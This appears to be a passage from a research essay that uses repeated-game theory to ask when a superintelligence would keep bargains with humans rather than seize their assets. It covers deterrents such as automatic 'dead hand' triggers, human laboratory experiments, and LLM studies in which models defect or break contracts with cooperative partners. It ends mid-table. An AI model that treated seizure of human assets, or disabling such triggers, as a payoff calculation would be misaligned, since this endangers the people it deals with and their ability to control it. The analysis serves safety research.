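We have treated A as the value of human assets after deducting the costs of taking them. Separating those costs shows how much they could help. If a share d of the assets would be destroyed and the fighting would cost C, the threshold is

δ* = 1 − g/((1 − d)A − C)

With assets worth 100, trade worth 1 per period and no other costs, the threshold is 0.99. If seizure destroyed 90% of the assets, only 10 would be left to take, and the threshold would fall to 0.90. If the net gain from seizure were no more than one period's trade, the superintelligence would keep the bargain at any level of patience.

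The risk of failure also lowers the expected gain from an attack. If the superintelligence gains A with probability q and otherwise loses L, its expected gain is qA − (1 − q)L. When A is 100, a one-in-ten chance of losing 800 lowers the expected gain to 10, the same reduction as destroying 90% of the assets. But a superintelligence can choose when to attack, and will usually prefer to wait until failure is unlikely.

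Retreating armies have often burned their own crops, which starves their own people as well as the enemy. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans might be able to destroy what an AI wants without much harm to themselves, because humans and AI systems would value different things. Their "dead hand" against AI chip production, for example, would let most ordinary computing continue on other hardware. They compare the dead hand to the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which helped to deter one during the Cold War. They also note that even an unreliable system for shutting down a dangerous AI would make conflict less attractive.

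The superintelligence might not believe the threat. If humans had to give the order, they would be unlikely to wreck the chip industry over one stolen power station. After a total seizure, the people able to give the order might be dead, or the superintelligence might offer to spare them if they held back. An automatic trigger would remove this choice, but humans would have to convince the superintelligence that it worked, and anything they revealed to do so might also help it disable the trigger. If it thought the trigger had only a 50% chance of destroying 90% of the assets, it would expect to keep 55 out of 100, and the threshold would be 0.98 instead of 0.90.

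Destroying chip factories would also leave land, minerals and power stations intact. A superintelligence with a large stock of chips and the ability to rebuild the factories would be delayed, but it would not lose nine tenths of its spoils.

The risk of a false alarm would also make the bargain harder to sustain. A 1% chance each year that the device goes off by mistake, ending both the trade and the value of the assets, would have the same effect as discounting the future by 1% a year. There is room for that if the discount factor only has to be 0.90, but little if it has to be 0.98.

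### Leaving less to take

People can also lower the threshold by limiting how much the superintelligence can take at once. Suppose they do work worth 10 a year to it, in return for goods that cost it 9, so that g is 1. If it pays at the end of the year, it can take the whole year's work without paying. The temptation is 10 and the reward is 1, so the yearly threshold is 0.9. If it pays monthly, the temptation and the reward both shrink to a twelfth, so the threshold is still 0.9, but per month. That compounds to only 0.28 a year, so even a very impatient superintelligence would pay.

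Instalments work because each one puts less at risk. They cannot protect homes, farms and power stations, which are all exposed the whole time.

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes villagers who dealt with this problem by having little to steal. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans of typically 70 or 80 traders travelled into the interior of west central Africa to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export from the Angolan coast. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and could leave with whatever they took. The villages were unfortified, and their inhabitants rarely travelled far.

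A village could refuse to trade with a caravan that had robbed it, but could not stop the caravan from robbing it again. Leeson contrasts this with the medieval merchants, who were weaker than the party they dealt with but could go elsewhere, while that party stayed in one place. People facing a superintelligence with no rivals would be more like the villagers.

The villagers could control how much they produced. If they made little more than they needed, a raid brought in almost nothing. Caravans that wanted more had to supply goods on credit and collect the ivory or rubber later, so killing or ruining the villagers would have meant losing the debt. Villages also demanded tribute from visiting caravans, which Leeson interprets as a payment for the risk of dealing with them. Tribute could not by itself prevent a robbery, since a caravan strong enough to rob the villagers could take the tribute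 back.

The evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. Some also describe caravans that lived by looting, so these arrangements made robbery less attractive but did not end it.

### Payment in advance

Henry Thompson builds his model of a superintelligence with only one chance to deal with people on Leeson's argument. It would steal any surplus zinc that it found, so people produce only what they need. It can then ignore them, which has a value I to it, or pay them now for zinc that they will deliver later. Trade is worth E when the zinc arrives, or βE at the time of payment, where β is the discount factor for the wait. It pays in advance if

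β ≥ I/E

If ignoring people is worth 8 and trading with them is worth 10, β must be at least 0.8 over the time between payment and delivery. If the zinc takes a month to produce, a monthly β of 0.8 is equivalent to about 0.07 a year, so the superintelligence need hardly care about the future. The value of human assets does not appear in the condition, because people have not yet made anything worth stealing. People also keep their side of the deal, because if they took the payment and produced nothing, the superintelligence would take what little they had to recover the debt.

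This depends on poor people having nothing else that the superintelligence wants. Thompson assumes that the superintelligence would gain less from robbing them than from ignoring them, since it would have better uses for its energy and computing power. That may be true of food stores and tools, but people also occupy land, and the ore is there whether or not they mine it. If the superintelligence could mine the ore with its own machines, I/E might be above 1, and no β would be high enough for it to keep the bargain.

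Staying poor would also cost people a great deal. If output rises with the square root of capital, a world with a tenth of today's wealth would produce about a third of what it does now. In the earlier dollar example, the superintelligence gained $6 trillion a year from trade and could take $600 trillion of human wealth. If people cut that wealth to $60 trillion and trade shrank in proportion to output, the trade would be worth about $1.9 trillion a year. The highest discount rate at which the bargain holds would rise from 1% to 3.3%. It would rise to 11% if trade stayed at $6 trillion, but poorer people would have less to sell.

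This protection would cost people two thirds of their income and most of their reserves against disease and bad harvests. Each person would still have a reason to save while everyone else stayed poor, so the policy would need as much enforcement as an embargo. A cheaper option would be to hold wealth in forms that a superintelligence might not want, such as houses, or could not easily take, such as education.

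### Giving the superintelligence more to lose

People could also try to raise the value of trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest a law forbidding AI systems to improve at tasks that the systems value and humans still do better. When P is zero, doubling g doubles the gap between the threshold and 1, which would lower a threshold of 0.99 only to 0.98. The law would also keep those tasks slow and costly for humans. Its penalties would have to matter to the superintelligence. If the main penalty were the loss of trade, a superintelligence too impatient to keep its bargains for the sake of trade would also be too impatient to obey the law.

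Others might refuse to deal with a superintelligence that had robbed people. If trade with these third parties is worth h per period, and they all stop one period after the seizure, the threshold becomes

δ* = (A − g)/(A + h)

If human assets are worth 100 and trade with humans is worth 1 per period, outside trade worth 10 per period lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90. Outside trade worth 99 would lower it to about 0.50. Third parties can deter even a total seizure of human property, because they keep their own assets and can go on withholding trade.

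Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, show that reputation can keep traders honest in a large community, even if any two of them rarely meet, provided they can find out how others have behaved. They describe how private judges, who enforced commercial law before states did, made reputation effective without everyone having to know everything about everyone else. Several superintelligences might keep records of one another's behavior more easily than medieval merchants could.

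Those superintelligences would have to care about how one of them treated humans. A rival could decide that robbing people who cannot fight back is little evidence of how the robber would treat an equal. The rival might also share in the spoils or plan to rob people itself. The robber could also offer better terms to anyone willing to keep trading, as Bruges did when it courted Cologne. If the others accepted, the robber would lose only what it conceded in those terms, and the h in the formula would be much smaller than the full value of the trade.

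## Laboratory tests of the condition with people

Experimenters can imitate an endless game in a laboratory by ending the game at random. After each round, a die roll or a computer draw determines whether the same two players will play another, and everyone knows the probability. Students are paid at the end of the session, so they have no reason to prefer points from this round to points from the next, and δ is just the probability of another round. Experimenters can set this probability above or below the patience threshold and see whether behaviour changes.

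Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978 and found a modest effect. When they raised the probability of another round from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36%. In their 1983 follow-up, cooperation was 37% at a probability of 0.5 but only 29% at 0.895.

### A possible future or just a longer game

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó objected that the students in both experiments had played against the experimenter, and that their pay was not proportional to their points. He had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play each other for money. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the probability of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, the games had exactly one, two or four rounds, and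 the students knew how many. If people cooperate more only because a game is longer, both kinds of session should give the same result.

After three games to learn the rules, students cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was 1/2, and 38% when it was 3/4. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated if the game might go on, compared with 11% if they knew it was the last. In the first round, 46% cooperated in the open-ended games, compared with 35% in the four-round games.

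Dal Bó also tested the threshold by using two payoff tables. In both, a lone cheater got 100 points and the victim got 10. In the first table, mutual cooperation paid 65 and mutual cheating 35, so δ* was 35/65, or about 0.54. In the second, mutual cooperation paid 75 and mutual cheating 45, so δ* was 25/55, or about 0.45. When the continuation probability was 1/2, which lies between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first table and 19% with the second.

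The threshold mattered, but most pairs failed to cooperate even when they could have sustained cooperation. The students' previous games also made a large difference. At a continuation probability of 1/2, students cooperated 38% of the time if they had just played games with a probability of 3/4, and 15% if they had just played one-round games. The formula for δ* is the same in both cases, but the students probably had different expectations of their partners.

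### What people learn with practice

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave people much more practice. Their 266 students at New York University each played between 23 and 77 games, changing partners after each one. A lone cheater got 50 points, the victim 12, and two cheaters 25 each. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, and the probability of another round was 1/2 or 3/4.

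The probability was below δ* in only one of the six combinations, which paired a reward of 32 with a probability of 1/2. Cooperation could not last in that combination, and first-round cooperation fell from 29% in the earliest games to about 6% in later ones. In the other five combinations, first-round cooperation rose on average from 39% to 50%, but it went up in some sessions and down in others. Practice therefore did not reliably teach people to cooperate, even when cooperation could last.

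Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. They used these data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found if their students had played more games. Raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 would have increased cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though the new partner was usually someone else.

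### A threshold that allows for doubt

The sucker's payoff S matters to players who doubt their partners, but the formula for δ* leaves it out. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, proposed including it through risk dominance, an idea from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. One strategy risk-dominates another if it does better against a partner who is equally likely to use either.

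Suppose that a player thinks the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to cheat in every round. The player's average payoffs from the same two strategies are:

Grim trigger: ½ × R/(1 − δ) + ½ × (S + δP/(1 − δ))

Always cheating: ½ × (T + δP/(1 − δ)) + ½ × P/(1 − δ)

The term δP/(1 − δ) appears in both and cancels. Grim trigger is at least as good if (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, and therefore if

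δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S)

The ordinary threshold δ* equals 1 − (R − P)/(T − P), and the new threshold differs only in having S instead of P in the denominator. Since S is lower than P, the new threshold is always higher.

For example, let T be 37, R 30, P 17 and S 0. Then δ* is 7/20, or 0.35, while the stricter threshold is 1 − 13/37, or about 0.65. At a δ of 0.5, a player who is sure that the partner uses grim trigger gets 60 by cooperating and 54 by cheating. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or always cheat gets an average of 38.5 from grim trigger and 44 from always cheating. Cooperation is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 74% sure that the partner uses grim trigger.

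Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011), derived a stricter threshold than the grim-trigger condition from axioms and tested it in the laboratory. When the two thresholds implied different effects from a change in the payoffs or in δ, cooperation followed the stricter one.

### Which threshold predicts better

The New York experiment gives the same answer. The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round, averaged over all their games.

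| Reward R | δ* | Stricter threshold | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

Two of the six combinations, a reward of 32 at δ = 0.75 and a reward of 40 at δ = 0.5, lie between the thresholds. In these, cooperation fell from 31% in the earliest games to 22% in later ones. In the three combinations above both thresholds, it rose from 47% to 71%.

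The pooled data show the same pattern, again for first rounds:

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ below δ* | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ at or above δ* | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| δ below the stricter threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| δ at or above the stricter threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when δ lies between the two thresholds, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-round games. The sucker's payoff explains some of these failures to cooperate. In one treatment, δ was 0.75 and δ* was 0.5, but a player whose partner cheated lost eight times as much as they would have gained from mutual cooperation. That put the stricter threshold at 0.9, and very few people cooperated.

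Even the stricter threshold is only a rough guide, since a large minority still cheat above it. Cooperation becomes common only when δ is well above that threshold, or when a player needs little confidence in the partner for cooperation to be the better choice. We calculated this required confidence earlier for Maor and Solan's players. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which of these two measures better predicts cooperation, because the two nearly always moved together in the experiments they pooled.

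Like the AI in Salib and Goldstein's model, a superintelligence could also doubt that people would keep the bargain. Suppose it would lose L if they attacked while it kept the bargain, for instance by wrecking its data centres, and neither side would gain anything if both attacked at once. If it thought people were as likely to attack as to trade, it would need a δ of at least 1 − g/(A + L) to keep the bargain. With assets of 100 and a trade value of 1, a possible loss of 100 would raise the threshold from 0.99 to 0.995.

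Having one player move first in each round can remove some of this doubt. As Ghidoni and Suetens point out in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, the second player then does not have to guess what the first will do, although the conditions for cooperation in equilibrium are unchanged. People could reassure a superintelligence by delivering their goods first, but they would then bear all the risk of being cheated. Talking beforehand might also help. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) proposes a separate critical discount factor for players who can talk before choosing their strategies.

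### Playing against a known grim trigger

When people play each other, it is hard to tell whether they cheat because they distrust their partner or because they misjudge the value of future rounds. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed the distrust by telling people they were playing a computer that always used grim trigger. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, δ* was 0.5. To earn the most money, a player should have cooperated in every round when δ was above 0.5 and in no round when it was below.

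University students in the main experiment each played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities (δ), according to the 2021 version of the paper. They cooperated in the first round 10% of the time when δ was 0.1 and 76% of the time when it was 0.7. Cooperation rose much more with δ than it does in games between people, which suggests that doubt about the partner holds cooperation back.

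Yet across two groups of students and a group recruited online, only 1% to 3% of participants followed the formula by making the best choice in every round, and 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. Between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after they had already cheated, which could only lose them money. Many others began by cooperating and then cheated in a round they guessed would be the last, although the chance of another round never changed, and they did this more as they gained experience.

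People with higher scores on a short reasoning test earned more and stayed closer to the optimal strategy. If that trend continued far beyond the human range, a superintelligence would follow the condition more exactly than people do. It would not cheat by mistake when δ was above the threshold or cooperate by mistake when δ was below it.

### When one side gains less

A bargain with a superintelligence would probably be very unequal, but nearly all the experiments so far gave both players the same payoffs. Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, recruited 770 students for games in which cooperation could benefit one player more than the other. A lone cheater got 10, the victim got 0, and two cheaters got 3 each. Mutual cooperation paid 9 to both players, 6 to both, or 9 to one and 6 to the other. A player who gets 9 from cooperating needs a δ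 of at least 0.14, and one who gets 6 needs at least 0.57.

| Payoffs from mutual cooperation | Cooperation at δ = 0.1 | Cooperation at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 40% | 70% |
| 9 and 6 | 12% | 32% |
| 6 and 6 | 11% | 34% |

The unequal game produced almost the same amount of cooperation as the game in which both players gained little. One player's larger gain did not help sustain the bargain, because the other player's threshold was still 0.57. Large gains for humans would likewise not make a superintelligence keep its word. When players swapped positions every round, so that both gained about equally over a long match, cooperation at a δ of 0.8 rose to 50%.

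Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that inequality harmed cooperation more when the same pair played 40 rounds. Cooperation was lower and less stable than in equal games, and long runs of mutual cooperation were extremely rare. The player who gained less was more likely to cheat after both had cooperated.

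Inequality in what the players own can also prevent cooperation. *Social dilemmas among unequals* gives a general condition for games in which players contribute their wealth to a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Player i will contribute if

(δ/n) × Σ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n) × eᵢ

where n is the number of players, e is a player's wealth, r is the factor by which the player's contribution grows, and the sum covers everyone except player i. The left side is what player i would lose next round if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what player i saves by not contributing now.

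With two players and a growth factor of 1.6, the richer player needs a δ of at least a quarter of the ratio of their wealth to the other player's. The threshold is 0.25 if they own equal amounts and 0.75 if the richer player owns three quarters of the total. Above four fifths, no δ below 1 is enough, because the poorer player has too little to withhold. Some inequality can help cooperation if the richer player's contributions grow faster, but cooperation always fails when one player owns nearly everything.

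Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) use evolutionary game theory in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* to argue that differences in power make reciprocal cooperation less stable.

### How far these games are from a seizure

The temptations in these experiments were mild compared with the one in the earlier dollar example. In that example, trade was worth $6 trillion a year, and its yearly value divided by the value of the assets was 0.01. The equivalent ratio in the laboratory games is (R − P)/(T − P), where a lower ratio means a stronger temptation, and it was never below 0.28 in the pooled data.

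Continuation probabilities were also too low to test the thresholds that such temptations require. The highest in the pooled data was 0.95, which only 36 people faced. In their games, δ* was 0.72 and the stricter threshold was 0.82, and 60% of them cooperated at the start of the seventh game. At a probability of 0.99, each game would last 100 rounds on average, and people would need many games to learn. Axelrod's second tournament used a probability of 0.99654, but its players were computer programs.

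The stakes were also small. Cheating a cooperative partner in Dal Bó's experiment earned a student an extra 12.5 or 17.5 cents, and students went home with about $19. Students who retaliated risked a few cents, so their willingness to do so is weak evidence of whether governments would give up a cancer treatment to punish a cheat.

People also bring human norms into the laboratory. In the experiment by Bland and colleagues, 40% cooperated at a δ of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.14, when cooperation paid 9 each. Cheating would have gained them 1 point and cost the partner 9. Participants who had shown more concern for others in a separate game were less likely to cheat. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* reports that people who care about others can sustain high levels of cooperation when they play only with one another. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* (2018)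 explains the main experimental findings by players' uncertainty about how much their partners like to cooperate. A superintelligence that cared only about its own goals would not have this liking for cooperation.

In nearly all of these games, the victim of cheating keeps playing and can cheat back in the next round. After that, the worst they can suffer is the punishment payoff. McBride and Skaperdas's coin-toss game is a rare exception, because the loser had no further move. But its players were evenly matched, and neither could choose to rob a weaker partner who had something to sell.

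## Repeated games played by AI models

Researchers have also run these games with language models as players. A purely self-interested model would cooperate only when the chance of another round was at least δ*. If a model cooperates regardless of that chance, something other than concern for future rounds is motivating it, and its cooperation is little evidence that a superintelligence would keep a bargain to protect future trade.

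### People playing against GPT-5.2

For *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) recruited 234 people in Lancaster and Birmingham to play seven games each. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the rest played each other. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, as in the earlier example, so δ* was 0.35 and the stricter threshold was 0.65. The chance of another round was 0.80, so a player needed to be only 27% sure that the partner would use grim trigger, rather than always cheat, for grim trigger to be the better choice.

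| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another participant | Before every round | 76% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations barely raised it further. With chat before every round, people cooperated slightly more with the AI than with each other, but the gap shrank to 3 percentage points in the last three games.

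GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of games, with or without chat. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person cheated first in nearly all of those. The AI almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and usually kept retaliating until the game ended. These roles are reversed in a bargain with a superintelligence, where the AI is the one tempted to cheat and people do the punishing.

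Anwar and Georgalos report that participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats combines people's and the AI's messages in the games with chat before every round. In those games, about 14 of the people's messages contained a threat, compared with more than 500 of the AI's, so at least 94 of the 108 threats made to partners who then cheated must have been the AI's. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether people would carry out the threats that a bargain with an AI depends on.

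The strategies that people used against the AI are better evidence about human threats. With chat before every round, an estimated 40% of participants cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% of those who faced another person. Tit for tat accounted for 40% of the strategies used against people and none of those used against the AI. Someone who cooperates unconditionally gives the other side no incentive to cooperate. These estimates are uncertain because unconditional cooperators and grim-trigger players behave the same way until someone cheats, and fewer than one in six rounds against the AI came after any cheating.

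The experiment used only one continuation probability, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 cooperated because another round was likely.

### Changing the chance of another round

The probability of another round seemed to have little effect on how early models played. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2023 experiment by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner in which two copies of GPT-3.5 played each other. The copies cooperated often, and changing the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating made little difference. Anwar and Georgalos also note that GPT-4, tested by Akata, Schulz and colleagues in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), did not respond to the continuation probability either, although it rarely forgave a partner who had cheated once. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), GPT-3.5 and two of Meta's Llama models rarely cheated first.

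Kasberger and colleagues later studied simple programs that learn by trial and error from the game's payoffs. Like people, these programs responded to the continuation probability and the reward. The early language models cooperated without regard to the payoffs, possibly because they had learned mostly from human writing.

A proper test needs continuation probabilities both below and above δ*. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played each other and standard strategies such as tit for tat. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, so δ* was 0.5. They told each model the chance that the game would end and instructed it to maximise its score.

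| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating when the probability of another round fell below the threshold, as the condition predicts for a self-interested player, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. In each tournament, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. At a probability of 0.25, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

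Gemini did not apply the formula exactly. With a 90% chance of another round, it cooperated in only 70% of rounds against grim trigger and lost points as a result. In one game with a 75% chance of another round, well above the formula's 50% threshold, it wrote, "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". A model can therefore mention future rounds in its reasoning without calculating their value.

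Two studies from 2026 tested newer models but used no probability below δ*. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) set the chance of another round at 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 with the same payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 played the same way at all four values. As the games became shorter, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less and GPT-5 became less willing to return to cooperation after cheating. Cooperation can last at the three higher values, so ignoring the probability there was not a mistake. Only 0.5 tested whether the models took the probability into account, because it equals δ* and is below the stricter threshold of 0.6.

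*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to maximise its own points. In single-round games, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, nearly always cheated. When the games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, the models gained on average 59% of what full cooperation would have added to their payoffs. They mostly justified their choices by their own gain. The newer models therefore seem to take into account whether a game may continue.

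Changing the chance of another round between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 made no difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, δ* is 0.5 and the stricter threshold is 0.67, so theory allows cooperation at all three values. The models may have switched from cheating to cooperating near the threshold or anywhere else between 0 and 0.7. When partners changed every round and could see each other's records, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, which no self-interested player should do.

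### Temptation, last rounds and instructions

Pal and colleagues also varied the temptation to cheat. Mutual cooperation paid 10, cheating a cooperator paid 10 + x and mutual cheating paid x, so δ* was x/10. They told the models only that the game would last "several rounds". As x rose, GPT-5 cooperated less and came close to always cheating, while Claude played the same way at every value from 0 to 9. At x = 9, mutual cooperation pays 1 more than mutual cheating, while cheating a cooperator pays 10 more than mutual cheating, a stronger temptation than in any of the human experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled.

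A known last round removes any self-interested reason to cooperate. When Pal and colleagues told the models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four of the five cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 cheated only in the tenth. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had models play against fixed strategies such as grim trigger and found that cooperation also differs between developers and between generations of models.

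A model that cooperates in a round it knows is the last is following a habit from its training. The habit may be welcome, but it does not show that losing trade would deter a superintelligence, because no trade is left to lose by then. The habit is also fragile. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to cheating almost every time, even though the game was still repeated and cooperation could have earned them more.

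The models that respond to the prospect of future rounds are better evidence for the condition, but they are less reassuring, because a superintelligence that followed the formula as Gemini roughly did would keep its bargains when g/A was high enough and take everything when it was too low.

### Thresholds for planning agents

Enoch Kang has worked out thresholds for several games and tested whether a model can sustain cooperation in them. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that infer a partner's strategy from past rounds and then choose a good long-run reply. It proves that, under certain assumptions, play among such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual cheating is also a Nash equilibrium.

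Kang calculates the lowest continuation probability that can sustain a cooperative arrangement in each of five games:

| Game | Cooperative arrangement | Response to a breach | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Both choose the same activity | None needed | 0 |
| Promotions | Two firms take turns cutting prices | Two rounds of price war | 0.16 |
| Lemons | A seller supplies good products | The buyer never buys again | 0.25 |
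| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Both cheat forever | 0.40 |
| Samaritan | One player helps and the other works | The helper never helps again | 0.50 |

In the lemons game, an honest seller earns 3 a round, while selling a bad product earns 4 once and nothing afterwards. The grim-trigger formula therefore gives a threshold of (4 − 3)/(4 − 0), or 0.25. In the battle of the sexes, neither player gains by departing from the arrangement even once, so it holds even without future rounds.

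In the Samaritan game, the helper, who punishes shirking by withholding help, must be patient too. The recipient loses 1 a round by working. By shirking, the recipient loses nothing in the first round but 2 in every later one, when help has stopped, so working is better if δ is at least 0.5. The helper gets 1 a round by continuing to withhold help, but could relent and get 2 once and then nothing, because the recipient would stop working for good. The helper will therefore keep withholding help only if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which again requires δ to be at least 0.5. Humans who threatened to stop trading with a superintelligence would likewise have to value the future enough to carry out the threat.

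Kang then had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small model, play each game against each other 20 times. The prompt described the cooperative arrangement and told the model to expect its partner to follow it. When the model chose its action directly, or predicted its partner's next move and replied to that, it never followed the arrangement in rounds 190 to 200 of any game. In a third procedure, the model inferred its partner's strategy and simulated how several of its own strategies would do against that strategy over many rounds. It then followed the arrangement 99.5% to 100% of the time, or 73% to 79% when it had to learn the payoffs from noisy results.

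These results suggest that planning over many rounds can lead an agent to cooperate instead of cheat, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at planning. They do not show that the planning agent would stop cooperating if another round became too unlikely. Kang set the chance of another round at 0.75, above all five thresholds. Kang also guaranteed the first 200 rounds, so another round was certain for almost all of the period that Kang scored.

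A similar condition applies to reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents take turns choosing whether to give up c so that someone else gains b. Everyone sees every refusal, and a single refusal permanently ends all help. An agent that helps gives up c now and expects to gain b one round later, so helping is worthwhile if δ is at least c/b. If c is 1 and b is 4, the threshold is 0.25.

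### Contracts in plain language

A bargain with a superintelligence would probably be a written agreement rather than a choice between two buttons. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) simulates two AI agents that negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks. Nothing forces either agent to comply. Sajja and colleagues note that keeping a contract may be against a party's own interest, even when the other party keeps it, unless something such as repeated dealing, reputation or a penalty makes compliance worthwhile.

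The decision in a repeated game has the same form as before. Suppose a supplier earns 10 from each contract it honours, 16 from one it breaks and 4 a period from other work if it loses the customer. Honouring the contracts is rational if the supplier's discount factor, δ, is at least (16 − 10)/(16 − 4), or 0.5.

In the simulation, the agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Telling them not to, or adding institutional incentives, reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but they earned significantly less. The grim-trigger condition predicts a breach here, because each run covered a single contract and an agent had no later business to lose. It also predicts cheating in a last round, yet most of Pal and colleagues' models kept cooperating there. Cooperation in a simple game is therefore a poor guide to how a model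 will treat a contract.

### Letting a model take everything

In all these games, the AI faced a partner of about equal strength, who could usually retaliate in the next round. No model could take everything its partner owned and end the game. None of the models was a superintelligence, so these results can show whether a model follows the condition's logic but not what a far more capable system would do.

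A closer test would give only the model the power to seize. In every round, it could trade and earn g, or take assets worth A and end the game. If it traded, the game would continue with probability δ. The partner would be a simple program that always traded, and the experimenters would tell the model so, just as Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko told people that they were playing a computer that used grim trigger. The experimenters would then vary g and δ, with A fixed at 100:

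| Trade value per round (g) | Patience threshold | Value of trading just below the threshold | Value of trading just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 83 (δ = 0.40) | 125 (δ = 0.60) |
| 10 | 0.90 | 67 (δ = 0.85) | 200 (δ = 0.95) |
| 1 | 0.99 | 50 (δ = 0.98) | 200 (δ = 0.995) |

A self-interested model would seize the assets in all three cases below the threshold and trade in all three above it. A model that cooperates out of habit would trade in all six. Experiments with students could hardly test the cases in the bottom row, where games last 50 or 200 rounds on average, but a language model can play thousands of games that long cheaply.

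The instructions would matter as much as the payoffs. Telling the model to maximise its points would test whether it can apply the grim-trigger condition, while giving it no goal would show what its training inclines it to do. The experimenters should avoid the usual wording of the prisoner's dilemma, because models' training data contains a great deal about that game. Even so, a model might recognise the test and behave better than it would if real property were at stake.

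In another version, the model would keep earning f a round after seizing the assets. If f were at least as large as g, a self-interested model would seize them however likely another round was. A model that traded more as δ rose would then be treating patience as a reason to cooperate when it no longer was one.

A last version would have the model play against people and let it steal a little at a time. Trade might be worth 50 a round to the person and 1 to the model, which could steal 5 in any round. After each theft, the person would choose whether to keep trading. Experimenters could then measure how often people give up 50 a round to punish a theft of 5, and whether the model steals again after a person forgives a theft.

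## Treaties, loans and foreign investments that only lost trade protected

Governments have often had the power to take everything a partner owned, which no experiment has let a player do to a real partner. The United States could take land it had promised to leave to Native American nations. A government can seize a mine a foreign company has built on its territory, or refuse to repay foreign lenders. The victims could often do little except stop dealing with the government that had cheated them. People might be in the same position if a superintelligence broke a bargain with them.

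| Case | What the stronger side could take (A) | What it gained by dealing honestly (g) | What it had after a breach (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties with Native nations | Land | Furs, allies and a quiet frontier | Income from farming and mining the land |
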